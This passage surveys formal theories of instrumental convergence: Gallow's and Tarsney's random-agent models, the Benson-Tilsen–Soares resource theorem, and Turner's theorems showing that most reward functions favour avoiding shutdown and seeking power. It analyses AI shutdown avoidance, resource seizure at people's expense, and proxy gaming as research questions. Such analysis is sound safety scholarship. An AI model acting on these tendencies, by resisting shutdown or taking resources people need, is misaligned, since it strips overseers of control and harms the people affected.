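His other objection uses an imaginary place called Dreamland. Suppose an agent can go to one of three towns or switch itself off. The "off" state has the highest utility in a quarter of the relabellings. Dreamland replaces that state with 97 harmless ones, in which the agent counts sheep in slightly different ways and can never leave. One of these has the highest utility in 97% of the relabellings. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers could solve the shutdown problem by building one. If they wouldn't, because the sheep-counting states are all much the same to them, then the number of states behind an option is little help in predicting which option agents will choose.

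The second answer is more believable, and Thorstad is quite sympathetic to it. Relabelling treats every pair of outcomes as equally alike, so the result depends on how finely we divide them.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow uses a full probability distribution. His agent, Sia, is superintelligent and perfectly rational, and nobody knows what she wants. Each way the world could turn out, W, has a utility D(W), which measures how well it would satisfy her desires, and P_A(W) is the probability of W if she does act A. Gallow makes three assumptions about our uncertainty over D:

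- we expect her desires to be equally well satisfied in every world, at some average level μ;
- for each world, D(W) is as likely to be a given amount above μ as the same amount below it;
- learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes others.

He then asks whether the probability that Sia chooses a particular act from a list of n is greater than 1/n. This is a weak standard for calling something a convergent means. With ten acts available, an act would meet it if she had an 11% chance of choosing it.

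Gallow also assumes that a description of a world includes what Sia did to bring it about, so no world can result from two different acts. He calls decisions described this way "grand world" decisions. In them, Sia can care about her actions as well as their results. For example, if she wants to calculate digits of π, she may not want to pause to seize resources.

For any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, because the difference between their expected utilities is symmetric about 0. That difference is a weighted sum of independent quantities, each symmetric about μ, and the weights add up to 0. So in a one-off decision of this kind, no act can have more than a 50% chance of being the best, because it would have to beat every rival, and it beats any given one only half the time. Gallow also proves that with n acts, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best.

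Within those limits, he finds three biases.

**Leaving less to chance.** Here Gallow adds the assumption that the values of D(W) all follow the same normal distribution. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, while each of two others leads to one of four worlds with equal probability. The average of four independent values varies only half as much as a single value. All three acts have the same average expected utility, but the certain act is more often very good or very bad. Sia chooses it about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30% of the time. In general, the spread is proportional to

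‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

which is 1 for a certain outcome and shrinks as an act spreads its probability over more worlds.

Suppose Sia will later choose between *a* and *b*. If she changes her desires now, she will choose *a*. If she keeps them, she will choose whichever she now prefers. She therefore compares one world (change and get *a*) with the better of two (keep and get *a*, or keep and get *b*). If D has the same distribution for all three worlds, each is equally likely to be her favourite, so she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time.

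This bias doesn't hold in every decision. Gallow imagines a Sia who has two buttons and only wants to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want to press the right one instead, and pressing the right one makes her want to press the left one again. She has no reason to protect her present goal, because changing it is the best way to achieve it. *Not changing* her desires also doesn't require her to survive. As Gallow pointed out in an online discussion, an agent that dies hasn't retained its desires, but it hasn't changed them either, and D has values even for worlds in which Sia never existed.

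*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* goes further and argues that rational agents have no general tendency to preserve their goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so giving it up isn't a failure to pursue a goal the agent has. This may show that changing goals isn't irrational, but Gallow's calculation still predicts that Sia will usually keep her desires, because she still has them when she chooses and uses them to judge both options.

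Sia is biased towards **having more choices later**. Suppose that each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and she is equally likely to like each one best, she takes the first only 10% of the time. Gallow shows that the bias exists whether she commits to a complete plan at the start or decides each day while predicting what she will do later, though its size may differ.

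This last bias can favour risking death, so it is not the same as a drive to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again, up to a limit of ten rounds. She has eleven possible plans, since she can plan to stop after any number of rounds from zero to ten. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, so if she is equally likely to choose each plan, as Gallow supposes, she has a 10 in 11 chance of playing the first round. Her overall chance of surviving the game is about 47%.

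Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better reasoning, better technology or more resources. If anything, he thinks the bias against chance may count against some of them, because nobody can predict what a cleverer Sia would do. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. He concludes that the convergence thesis has some "grains of truth" but is mostly false, and that the three biases don't by themselves make catastrophe the default result of building a superintelligence.

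### Whole plans and first moves

A commenter on a draft of Gallow's paper argued that in a long and realistic decision, most randomly drawn agents would start by gaining technology and resources, because these would give them more control later. Gallow replied that two biases would oppose each other here. More plans begin with a move that opens up further choices, but those plans may leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger.

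The commenter then objected that the result about pairs of acts has little to do with convergence when each act is a whole plan. Suppose ten plans are available and nine begin with getting fuel. In any pair, each plan is equally likely to be the better one. But if each of the ten is equally likely to be the best, the agent gets fuel first 90% of the time, and a claim about convergence should predict that first move.

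The commenter also proposed a case in which neither bias applies. An agent can change a number that describes the world by 0.01, up or down. If it first improves its technology, it can change the number by 0.1 instead. Either way, it has two options, each with a certain result. If the agent values each result independently, as in Gallow's model, improving the technology is no more likely than not to lead to the best one. But if its utility rises or falls steadily over that range, and the time the improvement takes is ignored, the agent will always improve its technology first, because it can then go ten times further in whichever direction it prefers.

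The disagreement is therefore largely about the third assumption, that whether an agent likes one world is no evidence of whether it likes similar worlds. Most goals people can name don't fit this assumption. Someone who likes having ten coins, for example, will usually like having eleven. Gallow's negative results hold for desires that vary independently from world to world, but they don't settle what happens when an agent values similar worlds similarly.

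### A random agent in a decision tree

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes weaker assumptions about the distribution and uses a simpler model of what agents care about. The agent moves through a *decision tree*. At some points it chooses a branch, and at others each branch has a fixed probability. Every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes, and the agent's utility depends only on which outcome it gets. Several paths can end in the same outcome, which Gallow's grand worlds rule out.

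A policy for the whole tree gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a *lottery*. Let L(t) be the set of all lotteries an agent can choose from at the start of a tree t. The value of starting at t is the expected utility of the best lottery in L(t).

Tarsney's *random agent* maximises expected utility, tosses a fair coin when options are tied, and gets its utility function from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

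- **Symmetric.** Swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely. This is relabelling again.
- **Regular.** The distribution doesn't rule out any region of possible utility functions. However narrow a range of utilities we pick for each outcome, there is some chance that all of them fall in those ranges.
- **Almost surely non-uniform.** The probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is 0, since such an agent would have no goals to speak of.

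Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

A convergent goal is then a ranking of trees that predicts how a random agent chooses between two of them. For two trees s and t, Pr(t) is the probability that the agent chooses the branch leading to t rather than the one leading to s. The ranking must predict correctly for *every* distribution that meets the three conditions.

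| Convergence | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least as likely to choose the higher-ranked tree | t ≽ s implies Pr(t) ≥ Pr(s) |
| Strict | More likely to choose the higher-ranked tree | t ≻ s implies Pr(t) > Pr(s) |
| Absolute | Certain to choose the higher-ranked tree | t ≻ s implies Pr(t) = 1 |

### Power as a larger set of lotteries

For Tarsney, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He makes "wider" precise in several ways.

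On the simplest version, *inclusion*, t gives more power than s if L(t) contains every lottery in L(s) and at least one more. This ranking is strictly convergent. An agent at t can do anything it could have done at s, so it is never worse off there. For any extra lottery, some utility function ranks it above everything in L(s), and so do all utility functions close to that one. By regularity, the agent has a nonzero chance of having one of these. Otherwise the two trees are tied and the agent tosses its coin. For example, suppose s gives outcome *a* for certain and t offers a choice between *a* and *b*. Ignoring agents who like both outcomes equally, half of all random agents prefer *b* and go to t. The other half prefer *a*, which they can get from either tree, so they toss the coin. In total, 75% choose t.

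The next version, *interiority*, requires L(s) to lie inside L(t) without touching its edge, so that t extends what the agent can do in every direction. Suppose s gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while t lets the agent raise any one outcome to 0.4 and leaves the other two at 0.3 each. The agent can then make its favorite outcome more likely at t than at s, whichever outcome that is. The general proof takes the agent's best lottery at s and moves a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. If the move is small enough, the new lottery is still in L(t). Every agent that isn't completely indifferent therefore chooses t, so interiority is absolutely convergent.

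Neither proof relies on symmetry, so the objection from Dreamland doesn't affect either result. Dividing an outcome into many similar ones can't make an agent worse off for having more options.

Several of Bostrom's convergent goals fit these definitions, given some idealisation.

- **Survival.** A dead agent can no longer affect anything, so it faces a single lottery. If it could produce the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival gives it more power by inclusion and usually by interiority. This assumes that its mere presence makes no difference. If people would react to a machine simply because it was still running, doing nothing wouldn't have the same results as being gone.
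- **Information.** Suppose one of two roads is blocked each morning, and each is equally likely to be the blocked one. Without a traffic report, the courier's chance of arriving in time is 0.5 whichever road she takes. With a free report, she can make it anything from 0 to 1, and she can still get 0.5 by ignoring the report. Free information never removes a lottery.
- **Resources.** Money, energy or computing power may help with any goal at all, which would be a case of interiority. Tarsney admits that this link is looser, because few resources help with literally everything.

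Gallow had already objected to arguments of this kind. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then of course power is useful, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody expects a superintelligence to collect those.

Tarsney replies that Gallow's target was power defined by an agent's own ends, whereas inclusion and interiority don't depend on what the agent wants. He agrees that the proofs are elementary but thinks the results are still informative, partly because they cover survival and information, and partly because they show that agents will give something up for power. Suppose the branch to t in the three-outcome example also carries a risk of ending immediately in the agent's worst outcome. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 gets 0.4 at t and 1/3 at s, so it will accept a risk of up to 1 in 6. One that values two outcomes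 at 1 and the third at 0 gets 0.7 at t and 2/3 at s, so it will accept up to 1 in 21. If t has more power by interiority, every agent with any preferences will accept some risk, but if t has more power only by inclusion, many agents won't accept any.

This answers the objection that the results are empty, but inclusion still has the problem that free candles count as giving an agent more power, since the agent can do everything it could do without them and a little more. Only interiority distinguishes money from candles, and it requires an improvement for every possible goal, which real resources rarely provide. Tarsney accepts that real options hardly ever stand in either relation, because nearly every choice rules out something that another would have allowed. He compares the results to theorems about free information or endless games, which are useful approximations even though free information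 and endless games don't exist.

### When more power doesn't attract more agents

Inclusion can't compare a choice between *a* and *b* with getting *c* for certain, although the choice seems to give more power. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to treat *c* as special. Tarsney therefore considers *permuted inclusion*, under which t gives more power than s if we can relabel the outcomes in L(s) so that L(t) contains all the resulting lotteries and at least one more.

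This ranking is weakly convergent. By symmetry, a random agent is as likely to prefer L(s) to its relabelled version as the reverse, and adding lotteries to the relabelled version can't make it less attractive. The ranking isn't strictly convergent, because the added lotteries may not make the relabelled version more attractive to the agents who would otherwise have chosen s.

Tarsney's counterexample has three outcomes. Going up gives them probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down leads to a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the first two outcomes, the lottery from going up becomes the first lottery from going down. Going down therefore gives more power, because it offers that lottery and another one.

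Let u₁ and u₂ be the agent's utilities for the first two outcomes. The third has a probability of 1/6 in every case, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The expected utility of going up exceeds that of the first lottery below by (u₁ − u₂)/6 and that of the second by (u₁ − u₂)/3. Both differences are positive if the agent prefers the first outcome and negative if it prefers the second. The table shows the expected utilities for an agent that values only one of them.

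| What the agent values | Up | Down, first lottery | Down, second lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first outcome | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Only the second outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so it goes up half the time. The extra lottery raises the value of going down from 1/2 to 2/3 for agents that would have gone down anyway, but it doesn't change which way any agent goes.

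Convergence is strict again if the relabelled lotteries lie inside L(t) without touching its edge, a condition Tarsney calls *permuted interiority*. An agent that is indifferent between L(s) and its relabelled version can then do slightly better than both at t. So can agents that only slightly prefer L(s), so they also choose t. For example, a choice between *a* and *b* meets this condition when compared with a coin toss between *c* and *d*. If the utilities are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, about 71% of agents take the choice. The convergence isn't absolute, because the other agents take the coin toss, including everyone who likes both *c* and *d* better than either *a* or *b*.

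| Version of power | t gives more power than s if | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | L(t) contains L(s) and more | Strict |
| Interiority | L(s) lies inside L(t), away from the edge | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | L(t) contains a relabelled L(s) and more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | a relabelled L(s) lies inside L(t), away from the edge | Strict |

### Why no ranking covers every choice

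All four versions leave many pairs of trees unranked. Tarsney proves that no ranking of *all* decision trees can be weakly convergent while its strict part, the cases where one tree ranks above another, is strictly convergent. This rules out a single number for power that would let us compare any two situations and predict which one a random agent would choose.

His proof compares the power to avoid an outcome with the power to promote one, when there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent veto one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The second option lets the agent favour one outcome, which then has a probability of 1/2, while the other three have 1/6 each. The table gives expected utilities for two kinds of agent.

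| | Veto one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A random agent will almost certainly choose the veto if nearly all possible agents are easy to please, and will almost certainly choose to favour an outcome if nearly all are hard to please. Distributions of both kinds can meet all three of Tarsney's conditions. A complete ranking has to put one option above the other or call them equal, and in each case its prediction will be wrong for at least one of these distributions.

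Tarsney mentions one natural measure of power: the highest probability the agent could give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all possible sets. This average is about 0.646 for both the veto and the power to favour an outcome, so they count as equal by this measure, although each kind of agent has a clear preference between them.

Stronger assumptions can fill such gaps. If we apply Gallow's conditions to the four outcomes, so that their utilities are independent and symmetric about a common average, an agent is exactly as likely to be easy to please as to be hard to please in the same way. It then chooses the veto half the time. Knowing nothing about the agent wouldn't give this answer without the added symmetry. Tarsney concludes that predicting choices like this one can take substantial information about the process that produces an agent's goals. For an AI system, that process includes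 its training, and he doesn't claim that training produces anything close to random goals.

His trees also leave out an agent's feelings about its own actions, which are the reason Gallow used grand worlds. Tarsney accepts that if agents can object arbitrarily strongly to seeking power, no goal is absolutely convergent. He suggests that weak and strict convergence might still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect it to be averse to power than attracted to it.

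### When absolute power is within reach

The gaps matter less for an agent with a chance of *absolute power*, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any possible lottery, so no agent can expect to do better in any other position.

Nobody could have that much power, but expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so an agent will find near-absolute power nearly as attractive. Suppose an agent could bring about any outcome it chose with probability 0.95. If its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0, this power is worth at least 0.95 to it, whatever the outcomes are. If its prospects are otherwise worth 0.5, it will accept a 47% risk of its worst outcome to get this power. If they are already worth 0.9, it won't accept a risk above 10%, because the power can't be worth more than 1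 to it. Tarsney likewise expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless they already have very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to get it.

One agent can have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they will go along with any topping one of them suggests. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power would mean taking it from others.

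How much we can predict from these results therefore depends on the world that future AI agents enter. If a single agent could plausibly come to control nearly everything, we can predict that it would be tempted to seek power, even if we don't know its goals. If many powerful agents keep one another in check, as people do now, seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life. In that case, the definitions often don't rank the agent's options.

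## Proving that a goal is convergent in a given environment

Proofs of convergence begin by specifying an environment, because whether a means is useful for most goals depends on the environment. For example, extra fuel is useless to a driver if one tank is enough to reach every town, and if the only filling station is a day's drive away, fetching more may not be worth the trip. Some proofs then identify a condition under which any agent in the environment will pursue a certain means, while others count the goals that favour pursuing it.

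### Taking resources from a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions. At each step, an agent allocates its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. Those actions can use up resources or produce new ones. A resource is anything that makes more actions possible, so technology counts as well as energy. The agent's utility is a sum with one term for the final state of each region, and it follows a plan with the highest total. It is *indifferent* to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there.

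A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that always returns the resources the agent puts in and at least once produces extra resources. Building solar panels is a typical example, since the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to some region, and let u be the highest utility it can get from the other regions without any resources from this one. The main theorem is that every optimal plan takes resources from the region if

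- the region offers a cheap lunch;
- what the lunch produces is enough to carry out a plan elsewhere that is worth more than u;
- the lunch uses only resources that this plan leaves free at the time.

A plan that takes nothing from the region gets at most u elsewhere, while the plan with the lunch gets more than u. The region contributes the same amount to the total either way, so the plan with the lunch is better. If the agent does care about the region, but its best and worst states there differ in value by only Δ, the theorem still holds as long as the plan with the lunch gets more than u + Δ elsewhere.

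Suppose a machine values each parcel it delivers in a town at 1. It has 10 units of fuel, and each delivery uses one. In a valley outside the town, it can use 2 units to drill a well that produces 5.

| | Utility without the well | Utility with the well | Does it drill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 | 13 | Yes |
| There are only 8 parcels | 8 | 8 | It may or may not |
| The well produces only 1 unit | 10 | 9 | No |
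| It values an undrilled valley at 2 | 12 | 13 | Yes |
| It values an undrilled valley at 5 | 15 | 13 | No |

The agent can leave a region alone for three reasons: it has no use for the region's resources, taking them would use up too many of its own, or it cares enough about the region.

The theorem applies to every goal that the extra resources would serve, but we need a separate argument that most goals are like this. It also shows only that the agent will take something from the region, not that the agent will strip it.

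Benson-Tilsen and Soares study stripping in a toy model called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits that can be 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, weighted by how much each region's 1s are worth. If one region has a weight of zero, and the other regions together start with at least as many 0s as that region has bits, the agent burns all of that region's bits or all but one.

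An agent that gives the region a positive weight still interferes with it, turning bits into 1s or burning them until at most one 0 remains. Anyone living there who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s is likely to lose it, whether the weight is large or small. A positive weight protects the inhabitants only if the agent wants roughly what they want.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI would take Earth's resources as well as those in space, unless extracting Earth's would use up more than it yields. They are responding to the argument that such an AI would ignore humanity because there is so much more energy in space. Their conclusion holds in their model because the agent acts in every region at every step, so extracting resources in one region never delays its work in another. A real machine may have to do one thing before another, and could then leave a region with a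 poor yield alone for a long time. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also predict that the agent will trade with people only while trading gets it more than force would.

Thorstad finds the theorem unsurprising, and compares it to his own indifference to the welfare of coffee beans, which he grinds up every morning. He adds that designers choose the weights and could give a large one to the region where people live. The Bit Universe shows why this might not be enough. He also suggests multiplying each act's utility by the probability that people would judge the act not to be catastrophic, or by the square of that probability. If drilling has an 80% chance of passing, squaring gives it a score of 13 × 0.64 = 8.3, and the machine stays out of the valley. However, the estimated probability is now a proxy, and an agent that searches hard enough may find unsafe plans with a high estimate.

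### Visit distributions and POWER

To count goals, we need to separate what an agent can do from what it wants. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, do this for Markov decision processes by recording how often a policy visits each state. Starting from state s, a policy π has the *visit distribution*

f(π, s) = expected visits now + γ × expected visits one step later + γ² × expected visits two steps later + …

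where each term is a list with one entry per state and γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.9, the entries add up to 10. An agent that stays where it is has 10 discounted visits to that state. One that alternates between its present state and another has about 5.3 visits to the first and 4.7 to the second.

To calculate a policy's value, we multiply each state's reward by its entry in the policy's visit distribution and add up the results. Let F(s) be the set of visit distributions available from s. This set depends only on the map, so we can study it without knowing the rewards. F(s) contains only one distribution if s is a shutdown state that the agent can't leave, but several if the agent has several places to go from s.

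Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an optimal agent does on average when we draw its rewards R from some probability distribution:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the value of s under the best policy for R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor in front turns the discounted total into a reward per step, so POWER stays finite as γ approaches 1.

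Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The largest of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), which gives most of the figures below.

| What the agent can do from the state | POWER |
|---|---|
| Only stay | 1/2 |
| Stay, or alternate with a second state | 0.59 when γ is 0.9 |
| Stay, or move to a second state and stay there | 2/3 |
| Move to any of three other states and stay there | 3/4 |

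The alternating agent gains less because it can enjoy the second state only every other step.

These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If we were certain that the agent wanted only to be in the shutdown state, that state would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare states across all relabellings of a distribution, as we did for utilities when we counted left and right turns earlier.

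### Containing a copy of another state's options

Suppose a left turn takes the courier to a village she can't leave. A right turn takes her to a market town, where she can stay for good or go on to a port and stay there. If we swap the names of the village and the market town, her only option after turning left becomes one of her options after turning right. Her options on the right therefore *contain a copy* of her options on the left.

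In general, one set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if we can swap some pairs of states so that everything in the second set turns into something in the first. Turner and colleagues prove two results for every γ:

- **States.** If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then s has at least as much POWER as s′ under most distributions of rewards.
- **Actions.** If the options after action a contain a copy of the options after action a′, then a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal under most distributions. This requires that the agent can reach the places these actions lead to only by taking one of them now.

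If an assignment of rewards makes turning left better, exchanging the rewards of the village and the market town makes turning right better, because the courier can do there exactly what she would have done in the village. Different assignments stay different after the exchange, so every assignment that favours left has its own partner that favours right. The assignments that favour left therefore can't outnumber those that favour right.

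But "most" here means only "at least as many". There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 to the three places. When γ is 0.9, turning right is best in four of them. When γ is 0.5, it is best in only three, so the two directions tie, which the theorem allows. The best turn changes for the assignment that gives 0.6 to the village, 0 to the market town and 1 to the port, because only the patient courier, with γ at 0.9, accepts a step without reward to reach the port.

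### Counting the goals that avoid shutdown

To analyse shutdown, Turner and colleagues consider agents that maximise average reward over the long run, so the time taken to reach a state doesn't matter. They prove that, given two sets of long-run outcomes, such agents tend to end up in the larger set if it contains a copy of the smaller and the outcomes in these sets share no states with the remaining ones. The agents therefore tend not to end up in any *particular* state where they could stay for ever, if they could choose at least one other such state.

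Suppose an agent can reach a shutdown state and three other states, A, B and C, and can stay in any of the four forever. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states. The agent goes to the state with the highest reward.

| State with the highest reward | Ways to assign the other three rewards |
|---|---|
| Shutdown | 6 |
| A | 6 |
| B | 6 |
| C | 6 |

So 18 of the 24 relabellings favour avoiding shutdown. Alternating between states doesn't change this, because the average of two rewards never exceeds the larger one. With n alternatives to shutdown, the share is n/(n + 1), which is over 99.9% when n is 1,000. Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most rewards favour staying alive, even though most of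 them are very different from the game's score.

The count depends on the agent's discount factor, γ. Suppose γ is 0.9, shutdown is one step away, and A, B and C are ten steps away, with no reward on the way. Let the four rewards be 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Avoiding shutdown is then worth at most about 3.5, while shutting down is worth at least 3.6, so all 24 relabellings now favour shutdown.

The theorem covers only average reward, although Thorstad presents the prediction about shutdown as holding for any discount rate. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes smoothly with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER for a perfectly patient agent also does so for a very patient one. They leave the corresponding result about which action is optimal to future work.

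Two of their examples show how a proof about options can mislead. In one, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Yet going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3, because the state with more POWER is a detour for most rewards. POWER is an average over goals, so large gains for a few goals can outweigh small losses for many. Similarly, if only a few destinations are far enough away to require refuelling, a filling station off the main road is a detour for most trips.

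The other example concerns options that exist but the agent can't find. Some choice of lottery ticket would make you rich, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent with an astronomical number of actions. From one state, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. From a second state, nearly all of them lead to a single outcome, and only one action leads to each of two other outcomes. With rewards drawn as before, a perfect planner has a POWER of 2/3 in the first state and 3/4 in the second. An agent that will never find the two rare actions has a POWER of 2/3 in the first state and 1/2 in the second. Their revised definition therefore replaces the best policy with the one the agent would use.

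Both theorems need an exact copy, and randomness in the environment can easily make the copy inexact. If a road is open 95% of the time and its counterpart 94%, swapping the names no longer turns one set of options into the other. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that later work will cover options that are almost similar.

### Agents that don't choose the best action

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumptions that the agent behaves optimally and that it can observe the whole state of its environment. They consider any rule that takes some parameters, such as a list of rewards, and gives a probability for each outcome. Roughly, the rule is *retargetable* from shutdown to the alternatives if, whenever the parameters favour shutdown, some relabelling of them favours the alternatives. They find that many different decision rules are retargetable, and that this is enough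 for a version of the same pairing argument.

Suppose the rewards for shutdown, A, B and C are 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order.

| Decision rule | Relabellings that make avoiding shutdown more likely than not |
|---|---|
| Pick the best outcome | 18 of 24 |
| Pick outcomes with probability proportional to e^reward | 18 of 24 |
| Pick the *worst* outcome | 18 of 24 |
| Pick at random | 24 of 24 |
| Always shut down | 0 of 24 |

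The result is more general than the one for optimal policies, but it is no longer only about instrumental goals. An agent that picks at random avoids shutdown 75% of the time because three of the four outcomes are alternatives to shutdown, not because avoiding shutdown is a means to anything. This may not matter for predicting what an agent will do, but it matters if we want to change what the agent does by removing its reason. Making shutdown the highest-reward outcome would lead an agent that picks the best outcome to shut down, but would have no effect on one that picks at random.

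The rule of always shutting down isn't retargetable, because changing the rewards doesn't affect it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a system whose response to a shutdown command doesn't depend on its rewards.

Other work assumes that an agent learns some goal during training, and considers only the goals consistent with the rewards it received, rather than every relabelling. Training determines the agent's preferences about familiar situations but not about new ones. If the agent first faces a choice between shutdown and its alternatives after training, and could have learned any of the remaining goals, it is likely to avoid shutdown.

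To stop an agent from avoiding shutdown, training has to make it prefer shutdown to every other state it may reach. In the example with four states, if training has taught the agent nothing about any of them, it still avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 relabellings. If training has fixed only the reward of shutdown, six relabellings remain. The agent shuts down in all six if shutdown has the highest of the four rewards. If shutdown has the second highest, the agent avoids it in all six, because one of the other states always has the highest.

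| | Kind of agent | Which goals count |
|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Optimal | Any goal that the extra resources serve |
| Turner and colleagues | Optimal | All relabellings |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Any retargetable rule | All relabellings of the rule's parameters |
| The result about training | Optimal for a learned goal | Those compatible with training |

### Thorstad's objections

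Thorstad argues that these theorems don't support the fear that AI systems will take control from humanity. He makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' version.

**The theorems are about shutdown, not about taking power from people.** Thorstad thinks a tendency to avoid shutdown mostly matters after an agent has set out to disempower humanity, when it would explain why people couldn't turn the agent off. The tendency doesn't show that agents will try to disempower humanity. Seeking POWER in the formal sense doesn't show this either, because POWER is only the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent might seek it to save whales or drink green tea. It's also unclear whether an agent keeps more options open by disempowering people, because, as Gallow points out, this leaves it with fewer others to interact with.

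Turner and colleagues concede much of this. They only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say that nobody yet understands formally when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else. The best reply is that the shutdown result matters even without the conjecture, because developers would want to turn off a misbehaving system whatever it was trying to do, and the system could resist this without planning to take over. The theorem about regions also supports the argument, since it concerns resources directly, and an agent can take what people need without wanting power over them. But the theorem assumes an agent that cares too little about people, and Thorstad wants an argument for that assumption.

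Dreamland reverses the prediction about shutdown, because most relabelled agents would go there and stay. The natural reply is that Dreamland's sheep-counting states are much the same to an agent, but Thorstad thinks this reply abandons the way of counting that produced the prediction.

We can give that reply and still count goals. An agent that doesn't care which way it counts sheep assigns the same reward to every state in Dreamland. Relabelling breaks up these equal rewards, so we end up counting goals that no such agent would have. If we swap rewards only between outcomes the agent treats as different, Dreamland is one outcome among four, and 18 of the 24 relabellings avoid it, just as 18 avoid shutdown.

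This repair requires us to know which outcomes the agent treats as different. It may care little about the differences between A, B and C. If all three are the same to it, only two outcomes are left, one from staying on and one from shutting down. The case for expecting agents to avoid shutdown therefore depends on the belief that staying on leads to outcomes that differ in ways they care about. That belief is plausible for an agent that can act in the world, but we base it on what we know about agents rather than on the number of states.

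**We can't predict what a given agent will do from facts about relabelled goals.** Thorstad notes that even if an agent is unsure of its goals, its expected utilities already reflect that uncertainty. So relabelled goals matter only if the agent might easily have had them. Thorstad gives an example where this is far from true, in which he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most relabellings of his values favour a crime, but he isn't just lucky to have the values he does, and adding more possible crimes to the list wouldn't make him much more likely to commit one.

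Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They point out that counting relabellings weights them equally, although some may be more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They reply that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The count can tell us how strongly training must favour the right goals. Suppose training is k times as likely to produce each of the 6 goals that accept shutdown as each of the 18 that avoid it. The chance of getting an agent that accepts shutdown is then

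6k/(6k + 18) = k/(k + 3)

When k is 1, this is 25%. To reach 90%, k must be 27. With a thousand alternatives to shutdown instead of three, the formula becomes k/(k + 1,000), and k must be 9,000 to reach 90%.

These numbers don't measure how hard the training is. Someone who learns not to hurt people rejects robbery, blackmail and murder, along with crimes nobody has mentioned, so a single lesson can make k enormous. Whether it does depends on how well the lesson carries over to new situations. Thorstad is optimistic about this for capable systems with a good grasp of morality, and the result about training-compatible goals shows what could happen if he is wrong. The theorems and his example don't establish whether he is right.

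Turner now shares some of these doubts. In a May 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an online post presenting the theorems, he called its narrow technical claims correct but the post "practically irrelevant to alignment". He mainly objected that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does. In the theorems, the reward function is what the agent wants, but in real training, reward strengthens the behaviour that earned it, and the agent may end up wanting something else, as the agent that collected useless keys apparently did. After a conference had accepted their paper, Turner and colleagues also updated it to point out that optimal policies can be very different from the ones real systems learn.

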